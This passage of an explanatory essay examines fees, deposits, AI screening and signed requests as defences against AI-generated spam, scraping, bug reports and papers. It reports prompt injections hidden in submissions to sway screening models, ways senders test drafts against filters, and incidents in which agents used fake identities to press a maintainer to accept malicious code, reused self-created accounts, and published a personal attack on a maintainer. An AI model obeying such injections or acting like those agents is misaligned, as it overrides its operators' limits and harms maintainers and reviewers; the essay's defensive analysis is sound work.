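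Price was probably not the main obstacle to Goodmail's adoption. CircleID's *Goodmail Shutting Down* (2011) reports that some companies struggled to get their customers to use the service even when they offered it for free. Goodmail's stamps were valuable to senders only if many email providers honoured them, and providers had little reason to do so until many senders used them. According to Netimperative, Goodmail lost access to Yahoo's users in early 2010 and a planned sale failed. It closed in February 2011. Compulsory postage would have faced a harder version of the same problem, because the first provider to refuse unstamped email would have cut its customers off from most of the people who wrote to them.

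Collecting postage was also expensive. If a card company charges a fixed 30 cents per payment, a one-cent stamp costs 31 cents. Selling a thousand stamps at a time for $10 reduces the fee to 3% of the price, but then someone has to keep a balance for every sender, check every stamp and settle disputes.

Hijacked computers would have caused further disputes, because a machine that sent 2,000 spam emails a day would cost its owner $20 a day in penny stamps. Owners would notice the charges sooner than they notice lost processor time, and a spending limit of $1 a day would protect them from large bills. But a spammer with a million hijacked machines could send 100 million emails a day within that limit.

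Even compulsory postage would not have ended unwanted advertising. In about 2008, the American post office charged at least 13.1 cents for each piece of bulk mail, and firms still sent plenty of it. In BU Today's *How to Kill Spam Dead in Its Tracks*, Van Alstyne said that certified email would reduce deceptive messages but might increase commercial ones. Postage favours senders who expect to earn the most from each message, whether or not the recipients want it.

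### Charging crawlers for each page

Websites have more control than a single email provider, because each can decide for itself whom to admit. Under the scheme in Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025), a site can let a crawler in free, block it or charge it a fixed price per page. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, collects the money:

1. The crawler asks for a page.
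2. If payment is due, Cloudflare replies with the price and HTTP status code 402, which means "Payment Required".
3. The crawler repeats its request and agrees to the price. It can save a step by stating the most it will pay in its first request.
4. Cloudflare sends the page and records the charge. It later bills the crawler's operator for all the pages together and passes the money to the sites.

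Billing in batches avoids a card fee on every page. Operators register a cryptographic key and sign each request, so nobody else can run up a bill in their name.

A per-page charge can cost scrapers far more than a hash puzzle. Copying PatronView's 1.5 million profiles would cost $1,500 at 0.1 cents per page, while a tolerable hash puzzle would add only about $3, by jsnell's estimate. But if a residential proxy costs 0.01 cents per page, a scraper that disguises itself as ordinary visitors could copy the same pages for $150. Cloudflare applies the charge only after its bot detection has run, so the site can't collect much more than it costs to escape detection. Scraper operators that want to stay on good terms with publishers, or fear a lawsuit, may pay more.

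So far, most crawlers seem to ignore requests for payment. Sites that use Cloudflare send more than a billion 402 responses a day, which the company concedes "too often go unheard". A crawler with no billing arrangement gets no page, so the charge effectively blocks it. TollBit, which gives websites a similar paywall for free, reports in *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* that it detected more than 22 billion visits by AI scrapers in the first half of 2026 and sent about 2.6 billion of them, or 12%, to the paywall. Scrapers that reach a paywall may leave without paying. Digiday reports TollBit's estimate that 30% of AI scraping in late 2025 ignored sites' published rules on which pages bots may visit.

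Cloudflare has since begun to move away from charging per page. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. The search company Ceramic.ai will instead pay participating publishers when their pages appear in its results. Cloudflare has not disclosed any prices, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations as 50% of crawls waste*.

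Paying for use may reward publishers more fairly, but it gives a crawler no reason to make fewer requests. Cloudflare estimates that more than half of well-behaved crawlers' visits are to pages that have not changed since the last visit. Crawlers would have to pay for these visits under a charge per page, but not under a charge per use. Cloudflare is therefore also testing a signal that shows crawlers which pages have changed, but this helps only with crawlers that want to avoid unnecessary visits.

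### What agents buy with x402

A system called x402 uses the same status code to let agents pay for data and services. The buyer's software receives a price and signs a permission to take the money. A company called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain, which is a shared public ledger. The payment is almost always in USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* explains that fixed card fees had made payments under a dollar uneconomic, while newer blockchains can settle such a payment for a fraction of a cent.

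Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports more than 138 million payments on Base, one of these blockchains. But three analyses of x402 found that the sums were small, and two of them found that purchases by agents made up only a small share of the money.

| Analysis | Coverage | Payments | Total value | After screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026, mostly on three blockchains | 109.6 million | Screened total only | $15.0 million |
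| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026, Base only | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026, three blockchains | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million, of which agents paid $0.15 million to $1.9 million |

Visa, which sells payment services, commissioned the first analysis and removed payments that looked like tests or fakes. The analysis describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals work out to about 14 cents per payment.

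*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou et al., 2026) traced who had funded each wallet and where the money went next. In 21% of payments, the buyer and seller were the same wallet or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% were between wallets that appeared to be linked, for example because the same source had funded them. Some of those may be a legitimate company's internal bookkeeping. Only about $188,000 could be shown to have reached a service listed in the system's main catalogue.

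*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) looked for payers that behaved like agents. The loosest test required small payments of varying size, and the strictest also required months of activity and other evidence, such as purchases from more than one seller. Hodge estimates that agents spend only $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. The estimate may be too low, because an agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price looks like a script.

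### Why blockchain fees did not stop fake payments

Blockchains charge a fee for every transaction, partly to stop anyone from flooding them. Ling and colleagues calculate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, or 0.26 cents each. That is about the price of Goodmail's cheapest stamp and enough to make most bulk email advertising unprofitable.

The fee did not stop people from generating millions of payments to themselves, because facilitators paid it for them. The payments themselves cost nothing, since the money came back. People also stood to gain from a high payment count, which observers treated as a sign of success and which Ling and colleagues describe as linked to rewards. To deter abuse, a charge has to fall on whoever decides to act, and here it fell on companies that wanted more traffic.

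The catalogue of services that agents can buy also attracted spam. Its 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 distinct recipients. Two sellers using templates created 19,496 of the listings. These earned about $2,234 altogether, an average of 11 cents each. A listing fee of 12 cents would have cost those sellers more than they earned, but it would not have bothered a genuine seller who expected to earn even a few dollars.

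### Submission fees

Many economics and finance journals have long charged authors a submission fee, often a few hundred dollars. In 2026, IJCAI-ECAI, a large AI conference, introduced a fee of $100 per paper, with the proceeds going to support its reviewers. A group that submitted ten papers owed $1,000, but the conference waived the fee for any paper whose authors had no other submission.

If a paper has a 2% chance of acceptance, a $100 fee deters its author only if acceptance is worth less than $5,000 to them. It may be worth much more to an academic whose job or promotion depends on publications. The fee works better against someone who submits papers generated in bulk, as long as they can't claim the waiver by putting a different author's name on each.

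Fees have an advantage over monthly caps such as arXiv's because they don't stop prolific authors from submitting more good papers. They also pay for some of the extra work. But an author without a grant may have to pay personally, and $100 is a much larger share of income in some countries than in others. Clarkesworld rejected a fee for a similar reason, although a fee would hurt its authors more than it would hurt most academics.

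### Bonded Sender

In the early 2000s, the email security company IronPort's Bonded Sender program took refundable deposits from companies that sent a lot of email. According to InternetNews' *NAI Links With IronPort's Bonded Sender Program* (2003), high-volume senders had to deposit at least $50,000. TRUSTe, a privacy organisation, checked their practices and monitored complaints. According to TechNewsWorld, a sender lost money from its bond when complaints exceeded a threshold.

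Microsoft (2004) announced initial success after using Bonded Sender for five months on its MSN and Hotmail email services. Return Path later bought the scheme, and its executives estimated that it covered about 35% of all inboxes, according to Adweek. It was apparently used far more widely than Goodmail. Email providers could use the bond as additional evidence about a sender, and nobody had to process a payment for each message.

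Some unwanted email still got through. In *too many FP's for RCVD_IN_BSP_TRUSTED*, Scheidell (2008) complained to the developers of SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, that email from bonded senders was more likely to be spam than not. This is only one administrator's experience, but the complaint threshold makes it plausible. Suppose the threshold is one complaint per thousand messages, and only one annoyed recipient in a hundred complains. A sender could then annoy a tenth of its recipients without losing anything.

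Bonded Sender also didn't help small businesses that couldn't spare $50,000, and spammers didn't have to join. Like Goodmail, it gave approved senders better treatment without charging anyone else.

### Attention bonds

Loder and colleagues proposed a deposit for each message, which they call an attention bond. The recipient chooses the amount, and the recipient's email system refuses messages from strangers who do not deposit it. After reading a message, the recipient either returns the money or keeps it. Recipients can exempt welcome senders, such as friends and colleagues, by adding them to a list.

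The sender usually knows what a message contains before the recipient does. A bond that senders lose if the recipient objects gives them a reason to act on that knowledge. A filter can only estimate from the text whether a message is unwanted, and spammers can change the text.

Loder and colleagues show that bonds can do better than a perfect filter. Suppose reading an advertisement costs the recipient 5 cents' worth of time and gives them nothing, but is worth 20 cents to the advertiser. A perfect filter blocks the advertisement, so neither gains anything. With a 10-cent bond that the recipient keeps, the recipient gains 5 cents and the advertiser gains 10. A recipient could also offer to pay the sender for messages that are expensive to produce, such as expert advice.

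A bond on every first message would require many small payments, each open to dispute. Critics at the time expected the payment system to cost billions of dollars and attract constant fraud. x402 suggests that the payments have become cheap, but it gives no reason to expect less fraud.

### How accurate the judge has to be

Let *D* be the deposit, *q* the chance that an abuser forfeits it, and *f* the chance that an honest user does. An abuser then expects to lose *q* × *D* per attempt, and an honest user *f* × *D*. In the earlier notation, an attempt at abuse costs *c* before the deposit and earns *p* × *v* on average. If taking part is worth *h* to an honest user, the deposit deters the abuser without driving the honest user away when

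$$\frac{p \times v - c}{q} < D < \frac{h}{f}$$

The left side is the smallest deposit that makes abuse unprofitable, and the right side is the largest that an honest user will accept. If the judge becomes less accurate, *q* falls and *f* rises, so the two limits move towards each other and may cross, in which case no deposit can both make abuse unprofitable and be acceptable to honest users.

The table starts with a $5 deposit and a fairly good judge. In the second column, abusers use AI to write convincing text, so the judge misses more abuse and suspects more of the honest messages.

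| | Good judge | Judge facing convincing AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Abuser's chance of forfeiting | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Honest user's chance of forfeiting | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Abuser's expected loss on $5 | $4.00 | $1.50 |
| Honest user's expected loss on $5 | 5 cents | 25 cents |
| Deposit that costs an abuser $4 on average | $5.00 | $13.33 |
| Honest user's expected loss on that deposit | 5 cents | 67 cents |

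With the weaker judge, a $5 deposit no longer deters abuse that earns between $1.50 and $4 per attempt. It would still easily deter a phishing email worth 32 cents. Raising the deposit to $13.33 restores the original deterrent, but an honest user's expected loss is then 13 times what it was before.

Many recipients won't judge the messages they get. If the system returns the deposit unless someone objects, and half the recipients never look, an abuser's chance of losing it falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If the system instead keeps the deposit until someone approves the message, honest senders lose their money whenever a recipient doesn't respond.

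Honest users also need enough cash to cover their deposits until they get them back. A small business that writes to 20 strangers a day and waits a week to get each $5 deposit back has $700 tied up at any time, even though it expects to lose only $1 a day to the good judge's mistakes.

Deposits could also discourage speculative bug reports, which may be worth sending even when the project pays only for real flaws. In the earlier example, an agent-written report had an expected profit of $39.50. With the good judge, a deposit of about $49 removes that profit, and an honest reporter expects to lose 49 cents. The weaker judge requires a deposit of about $132, and the honest reporter's expected loss rises to $6.58.

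These figures hold only if the judge can tell an abuser from someone who has made an honest mistake. Many people who sent false reports to curl believed they had found a flaw. If a project kept the deposit for every incorrect report, a beginner who was right one time in four would lose the $49 three times out of four, an average of about $37 per report. The project could return deposits to people who had made a serious effort, but AI can make a careless report look careful. A working reproducer would be easier to judge than effort, so the project could return the deposit to anyone who supplied one.

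### Judges who profit from forfeits

A recipient who keeps forfeited bonds has a reason to call every message unwelcome. Loder and colleagues give four reasons why recipients might still return the money:

- Returning a bond shows the sender that the recipient is interested.
- A reputation for returning bonds attracts senders who couldn't otherwise afford to write.
- Recipients may have to compete for the attention of senders who can write to only a few people.
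- Two people who expect to keep writing to each other can save trouble by not charging.

These reasons are strongest when the recipient wants to hear from more people. They don't restrain someone who simply wants to collect money.

Recipients may also set the bond too high. Suppose each message wastes an average of 10 cents' worth of its recipient's time, and its value to the sender is equally likely to be anything between zero and $1. A charge of 10 cents would cover the harm, and nine in ten senders would pay it. But by Loder and colleagues' formula, a recipient who keeps every bond earns the most by charging 55 cents. Fewer than half of the senders would then write, and the combined benefit to senders and recipients would be a quarter lower than at 10 cents.

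AI agents could make this worse by posing as recipients. An operator could create thousands of inboxes that appear to belong to promising customers, use agents to attract messages, and keep every bond. If each bond were 10 cents, an inbox that attracted ten messages would earn $1, more than three times the 30 cents the account cost.

Loder and colleagues suggest giving forfeited bonds to charity or to other users, so that recipients have no reason to lie about whether a message was unwanted. But recipients then also have less reason to report abuse, and they aren't compensated for wasted time. A compromise would be to pay the recipient a small fixed amount for each message read, whether or not they report it, and send the rest of any forfeited bond elsewhere. The payment would have to be small enough that fake inboxes don't earn back their cost.

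Judges can also be biased in favour of senders. An organisation that earns its fees from the senders it certifies loses a customer when it expels one, so it may set a lenient complaint threshold.

### Poorer users

A $5 deposit is worth about nine minutes' work at the average American wage and 55 minutes at the average Russian one. A $5 fee would be too expensive for many people, and even a refundable deposit could stop someone who has no money to spare that week.

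A platform could give everyone some free actions before charging, but the free allowance then becomes an abuser's cheapest option. If an account costs 30 cents and comes with ten free messages, each of those messages costs the abuser 3 cents, no matter how large a deposit the eleventh requires. The same allowance is safer when identities cost more. At $25 per identity, the median price Mehta found for jobs such as credential fraud, each of the ten messages would cost $2.50.

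Charging only for first contact, as attention bonds do, also helps poor users who mostly write to people they know. It does little for people looking for work or housing, who have to write to strangers. A platform can waive their charge if someone they know vouches for them, but newcomers without contacts will still have to pay.

### Stolen cards

An abuser who pays with a stolen card spends someone else's money. If a stolen card bought for $10 covers a hundred $5 fees before its owner or the bank notices, each fee costs the abuser 10 cents. The platform may not keep the money, because the bank can take it back and charge the platform for the dispute. Criminals also use small online payments to test whether stolen cards still work, so a small fee can attract people who have no interest in the service.

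Deposits could also let someone turn a stolen card into cash by paying with the card and asking for the refund in a different form. The platform can prevent this by refunding only to the original card. It can also wait before it counts a payment as final, though this delays honest newcomers.

Payments in USDC avoid card disputes because a bank can't reverse them. This protects the platform but not its users. If a thief empties a user's wallet, or the user's agent pays the wrong seller, the user must rely on a voluntary refund. Visa notes that it's unclear who should be responsible when an agent makes a mistaken purchase, and that there is no settled way to undo a payment that has passed through several agents.

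### Abuse worth more than any tolerable charge

A deposit reduces the problem of large prizes but doesn't solve it. The false compensation claim in the earlier example had an expected gain of $500, so it would take a $500 fee to deter it. A $625 deposit would do the same if a false claimant had an 80% chance of forfeiting it. An honest claimant with a 1% chance of forfeiting would expect to lose $6.25 instead of the $500 fee, but would still need to have $625 available. With the weaker judge, the deposit would have to be about $1,667, and the honest claimant would expect to lose $83.

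For claims like these, an office could, for example, hold back half of each award for a year as security and keep it if an audit finds fraud. If audits catch 80% of false claims, the expected gain from one falls from $500 to $300, and nobody has to pay anything in advance. Removing the remaining expected gain would then take a deposit of $375, compared with $625 without the holdback. Honest claimants would wait a year for half of their money, which some of them may need sooner.

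## Cheap screening by the receiver

A receiver can make items cheaper to process instead of making them more expensive to send. A model reads everything that arrives and passes only the promising items to a person. The software company Elastic argues in *Agents vs. agents* that if AI can write security reports for almost nothing, it should also be able to sort them for almost nothing.

### The cost of writing and reading

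Model providers charge less for reading than for writing. OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing* both list output tokens at five times the price of input tokens for their main models. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna.

At these prices, a 750-word email of 1,000 tokens costs 0.05 cents to write and 0.01 cents to read. Rereading 2,000 tokens of stored screening instructions and writing a short verdict adds about 0.003 cents, so the receiver pays about a quarter of what the sender pays.

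The receiver can easily lose that advantage. A spammer can write one message and send it a million times, while the screening model has to read every copy unless a simpler program removes the duplicates. The receiver may also need a better model than the sender. Claude Opus 5.5 would cost 0.4 cents to read the same email, eight times the cost of writing it with Luna. Having Luna reason for 5,000 tokens before deciding would cost 0.25 cents.

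Small costs per email also add up at a large provider. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. If each had 1,000 tokens, having Luna read them all would cost about $1.9 million a day, so a provider has good reason to remove most of them with simpler filters first.

For longer items, the cost of screening should be compared with the cost of a person's time. Elastic spends about $2 to assess a typical security report, which would take a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes, or $30 to $60 at $60 an hour. An agent might write the report for 50 cents, so the sender still spends less than the receiver, but the gap is much smaller than when an engineer does the assessment.

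### A flood that is 95% junk

Suppose an office receives 10,000 items, 95% of which are junk. Its screen rejects 90% of the junk and 2% of the good items.

| | Good items | Junk |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 500 | 9,500 |
| Rejected by the screen | 10 | 8,550 |
| Passed to staff | 490 | 950 |

Only 34% of the items that reach staff are good, even though the screen makes few mistakes, because junk far outnumbered good items before screening. Staff still have far less to read. If each item takes $10 of their time, the screen saves $85,600 and, at a cent per item, might cost $100 to run.

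The ten good items that screening rejects can cost the office much more than the inference. If each is worth $1,000, the office loses $10,000. Screening stops being worthwhile when a lost item is worth more than about $8,550, which is possible for a serious security flaw. Finding the lost items by hand is expensive because staff would have to read an average of 856 rejected items for each good one.

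If the amount of junk doubles, the screen still rejects ten good items, but 1,900 pieces of junk reach staff. The screen would have to catch 95% of the junk instead of 90% to keep their workload the same. In a quiet office where 95% of items are good, the same screen would reject 190 good items and 450 pieces of junk, so 30% of its rejections would be mistakes. An office that installs a strict screen during a flood should therefore loosen it when the flood ends.

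### Screening security reports

Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Its screening agent checks whether each claim makes sense, who could realistically exploit the flaw, and whether that person would gain new access. A second review scores the report before taking the first analysis into account. A person makes the final decision.

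The agent agreed with past human decisions on 85% of 764 reports. That is less impressive than it sounds because most reports are bad. The agent rejects roughly 70% of reports, and if people had rejected a similar share, a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them about 70% of the time. On a sample of 300 reports, five rounds of corrections raised precision from 52% to 68%, so people had presumably rejected about a third of the reports the agent would still have accepted. Elastic doesn't say how many genuine reports the agent would have rejected, which is the error that matters most in the example above.

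Much of the improvement came from knowledge of Elastic's products and past decisions. For instance, about 40% of the reports Elastic receives about crashing a service describe overwhelming it with thousands of requests, which the programme does not count as a flaw. Nitu, in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, similarly found that a general-purpose model could summarise reports but, without such knowledge, could not reliably judge them. A small open-source project may have nobody with time to write this knowledge down.

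### Screening papers and reviews

Academic conferences have mostly used AI to detect AI writing, which is a different task from judging quality. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested detectors on reviews of scientific papers. The table shows how often the two commercial detectors labelled a review as AI-generated.

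| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written entirely by AI | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Written by a person, polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written entirely by a person | 0% | 1% |

The human reviews dated from 2017 or earlier and may have been in the detectors' training data, so the last row could be too optimistic. Many conferences allow reviewers to polish their writing with AI. Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% error rate would produce 2,250 false accusations across 75,000 reviews, though this assumes that every reviewer used AI for polishing.

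Detectors differ most on such mixed text. Of the reviews from about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, Pangram's model labelled 24% as AI-generated. *Sem-Detect* (2026) labelled only 5% as AI-generated and put many more in a middle category for reviews that AI had refined. Complaints from authors support Pangram's labels in the clearest cases. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found 58 complaints that a review was AI-generated, and Pangram had independently flagged 50 of those reviews.

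ICLR (2026) ran two detectors on all its reviews and, rather than let the software decide, told the senior reviewers which reviews both had flagged, as one sign of possible low quality. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach at ICML, another large conference. The organisers hid instructions in each paper telling any AI that read it to include two phrases, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who had agreed not to use AI but pasted the paper into one and copied out its answer would probably submit both phrases.

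The organisers found 795 such reviews and had a person check every one. They put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. But the method catches only careless reviewers, as they acknowledge, and a reviewer who knows about it can easily avoid it.

Models that judge a paper's content sometimes flag problems that aren't there. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that for most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems flagged in clean copies of papers were clearly false, but for the worst system 22.7% were. With one set of instructions, GPT-5.5 flagged 69 problems in 15 machine-learning papers, and nine of those flags were clearly false. An editor could use the flags to decide what to check, but rejecting every flagged paper would mean rejecting good ones too.

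### Screening email

Email providers have the most experience with automatic screening, and they stop nearly all ordinary spam. Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) found that Microsoft 365's basic filter stopped 25,502 of 25,610 spam messages and all 3,704 phishing messages in a May 2026 test. The filter also blocked five of 376 legitimate emails, or 1.3%. With so few legitimate emails, sampling error alone means the true share blocked could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%. Virus Bulletin also warns against applying these results to other Microsoft 365 customers.

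Microsoft's own figures are far better. Redmond Magazine (2025) reports that Microsoft's more advanced service missed 0.003% of malicious emails and wrongly blocked 0.001% of clean ones. The gap may partly reflect the better service, but people also don't report missing emails they never knew about.

Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. At exactly 99.9%, about 14 million bad messages a day would still get through. In 2024, a new language model blocked 20% more spam than before, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*.

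New, individually written messages are much harder to catch. Teesside University describes a test of 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4, in which Yahoo blocked 90%, Gmail 14% and Outlook 4%. Czybik and colleagues tested a university filter that flagged only one of 3,949 emails. Real spam usually arrives in large campaigns, so a provider can recognise repeated text and suspicious senders. The provider has fewer such clues when an operator's agents write each message separately and send it from an established account.

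### How senders get past a screen

A sender with access to a filter can test messages before sending them. Fortune (2025) notes that detection tools have to be publicly available to be useful, which also makes them easier to evade. Suppose each draft independently has a 5% chance of passing a filter. The sender needs 20 drafts on average, which cost about 1.3 cents to write and test at Luna's prices. After that, the sender can reuse whatever worked.

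Keeping the filter private forces senders to test it with real submissions. A rate limit then slows the testing, and a charge for new accounts makes it more expensive. But if honest senders don't know why the filter rejected them, they can't easily correct a mistake.

Submissions can also contain prompt injections, which are instructions aimed at the screening model, such as a command to recommend acceptance written in invisible text. ICML's hidden phrases worked the same way, and most of the models its organisers tried followed them more than 80% of the time. A model may be less likely to follow an instruction to change its verdict than one to include a harmless phrase, but a receiver can't count on that.

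Elastic considers prompt injection the most likely attack on its system because anyone who can submit a report can try it. Its screening agent therefore can't contact reporters, approve payments or use the password for the reporting platform. These restrictions limit the damage, but a successful injection could still move a bad report to the top of the queue.

A detector of AI writing also fails when both good and bad submissions are written with AI. *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) describes a workload of 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all AI-written. Rejecting the AI-written reports would discard nearly all of them, including those that describe real flaws. At curl, where almost every report also seemed to involve AI, about one in six described a real vulnerability.

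### The arms-race argument

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) that writing no longer takes enough effort to act as a barrier. Once senders use AI to write, receivers can't keep up without using it to screen. Each side then adapts to the other, and the receivers never gain a lasting lead.

They still think receivers should use AI, because the volume is unmanageable otherwise. They also welcome some of the extra submissions, because AI gives a scientist with poor English or a citizen writing to a legislator help similar to what wealthy people have always got by hiring writers. They object to fraud, such as a lobbyist using AI to pose as thousands of citizens. They expect that magazines wanting only human writing will eventually have to limit submissions to authors they trust, the outcome Clarke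 feared for new writers.

In the comments, a reader using the name somebody argued that a journal should be able to recognise a good paper regardless of who or what wrote it. Another, Winter, answered that there aren't enough reviewers to read everything, and that AI can invent measurements to fit any theory. Exposing such a fraud would mean repeating the experiment, which is too expensive to do often. A third, wiredog, supported AI moderation as a first step but warned that appeals could overwhelm the people who handle them.

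The measurements since then support only part of the argument. In *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2023), Schneier predicted that detectors would lose, but the best ones now recognise almost all text written entirely by AI. Saha and colleagues had a model paraphrase AI-written reviews to disguise them, and Pangram still labelled 92.8% as AI-generated or mixed. Mixed writing remains an unsolved problem, however, and better detection doesn't help a receiver who needs to know whether a claim is true.

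A screen can also be useful even if senders adapt to it. If it stops 90% of attempts, it cuts the chance of success, *p*, to a tenth of what it was. That would remove almost all the profit from a phishing email worth 32 cents. Senders respond by looking for messages that pass more often, so the receiver has to keep paying to update the screen.

### Evidence that is cheap to check

Receivers have a more durable advantage when they can demand evidence that is hard to produce but easy to check, such as a working exploit or a mathematical proof. Unlike the solution to a hash puzzle, which has the same property but is useless, this evidence is what the receiver wanted in the first place.

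Elastic tests some reports by following the reporter's steps on a temporary copy of its software, which costs $0.80 to $4.90 per attempt. About half of the tests confirm the finding. In many of the others, the reporter had used an old version or misunderstood how the product was supposed to work. Because the steps could be an attack, Elastic runs them on a machine that holds no useful passwords and shuts down after 30 minutes. It screens out the obviously bad reports before testing, since testing 10,000 reports would cost at least $8,000.

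Mathematics allows even stronger checks. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. Eloquent writing and hidden instructions do not affect this check. A referee does not have to follow the argument but must still confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims and that the proof adds no unapproved assumptions. Otherwise, a sender could define a term so that an impressive-sounding theorem becomes trivial. A journal can avoid most of the referee's work by publishing its own formal statement and inviting proofs.

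These checks establish that a claim is true, but not that it deserves attention. An agent could submit thousands of correct but uninteresting theorems, just as an automated scanner reported dozens of real but minor bugs to curl. The receiver still has to limit the number of submissions or judge their importance.

Many submissions have no equivalent evidence. No program can verify that a story is worth reading, that an applicant would be a good colleague, or that a claimant suffered as much as they say. An experimental paper can include its data and code, but rerunning the code doesn't show that anyone made the measurements.

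A receiver can sometimes check one part of a submission with little effort. ICLR used software to look for references to papers that did not exist. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so the conference rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had reviewed it. An invented reference is good evidence of carelessness, but a paper with real references may still be unsound, and an agent can check its own references before submitting.

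### Charging only doubtful items

A receiver can combine screening with a charge by accepting the clearly good items for free, rejecting the clearly bad ones, and asking for a deposit on the rest. Liu and Camp's email scheme similarly imposed most of its computation on senders whose messages looked suspicious. Suppose the office in the earlier example divides its 10,000 items this way:

| | Good items | Junk |
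|---|---|---|
| Accepted for free | 400 | 50 |
| Doubtful, deposit required | 90 | 900 |
| Rejected | 10 | 8,550 |

If the deposit deters all the doubtful junk but no honest senders, staff read 540 items instead of 1,440, and 91% of those 540 are good. Only 18% of honest senders have to pay it. The office could also let rejected senders, including the ten wrongly rejected, pay the deposit to have a person read their item.

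But the deposit can easily do more harm than the screen. If a third of the 90 doubtful but honest senders can't or won't pay, the office loses 30 good items, three times as many as the screen rejects by mistake.

NeurIPS, a third large AI conference, used a version of this system that required effort instead of money. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required authors to write most of the text themselves. NeurIPS (2026) used Pangram to check each paper in passages of about 100 words. The organisers rejected 178 of 969 papers outright, including every paper in which Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text. Another 123, mostly with 80% to 90% of their text flagged, could stay only if their authors supplied earlier drafts and showed that AI had not added new content. The other 668 papers needed no further action from their authors.

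The organisers argued that authors who rely heavily on AI should have to show that they used it properly, rather than leaving reviewers to find out. But an agent could probably fake a convincing series of drafts for a few dollars, which it couldn't do with a deposit.

A sender asked for a deposit also learns, without paying anything, that the draft failed the screen, and can revise it and try again under another name. The receiver could prevent this by taking a deposit from everyone before screening and immediately returning it for items that clearly pass, but then every honest sender would need the money in advance.

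Who bears the burden also depends on what the receiver treats as doubtful. OpenAI found signs that early detectors of AI writing might wrongly flag people learning English more often than others, so a charge based on writing style could fall mainly on them. A software project could instead require a deposit only for reports that lack a working demonstration of the flaw. Anyone who had found a real flaw could usually avoid the deposit by supplying one.

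## Charging and identifying the people who run agents

A deposit discourages people from sending something doubtful because they could lose their own money. When an agent forfeits a deposit, its operator loses the money, so a charge or penalty usually works only if it changes how operators set up and supervise their agents. Influencing operators is much easier when a website can tell which one is responsible.

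### Agents that keep going

Suppose an operator gives an agent a $50 budget and tells it to open an account on a site that charges $5. If the account is worth only $1 to the operator, they would give up at the payment page if they were signing up themselves. The agent may pay, because it has the money and nobody told it what the account was worth.

Agents can also pursue a task in ways their operators never intended. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several fake identities it had created to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer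 refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

One agent also left instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found the instructions and used the accounts. The later agents would therefore not have had to pass any barrier at sign-up.

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs without this fault. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the providers' safety filters, so the test can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

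Anthropic also describes a case outside testing in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. Most people would have dropped the matter, if only to protect their own reputation.

Because of the incident, AISI now has to justify giving agents internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this kind of arrangement an oversight layer, which detects when an agent may need help or correction and lets a person or another program step in. For example, an operator could use one to require approval for every payment above $1. If each approval took a person 30 seconds, it would cost about 29 cents at the average American wage, which is reasonable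 for a few large purchases but not for thousands of small ones.

An oversight layer doesn't stop an operator who wants the abuse to happen. It also doesn't help when a thief runs agents on a stolen account, because the thief makes the decisions and the account's owner gets the bill.

### Signed requests

A website can't hold an operator to anything if it doesn't recognise the operator's agents. At present, many agents identify themselves by a name in each request, which anyone can copy, or by their internet addresses, which several customers of a cloud company may share. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that uses cryptographic signatures instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

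1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the published key and checks the signature. It can store the key for later requests.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether a user authorised what it is doing.

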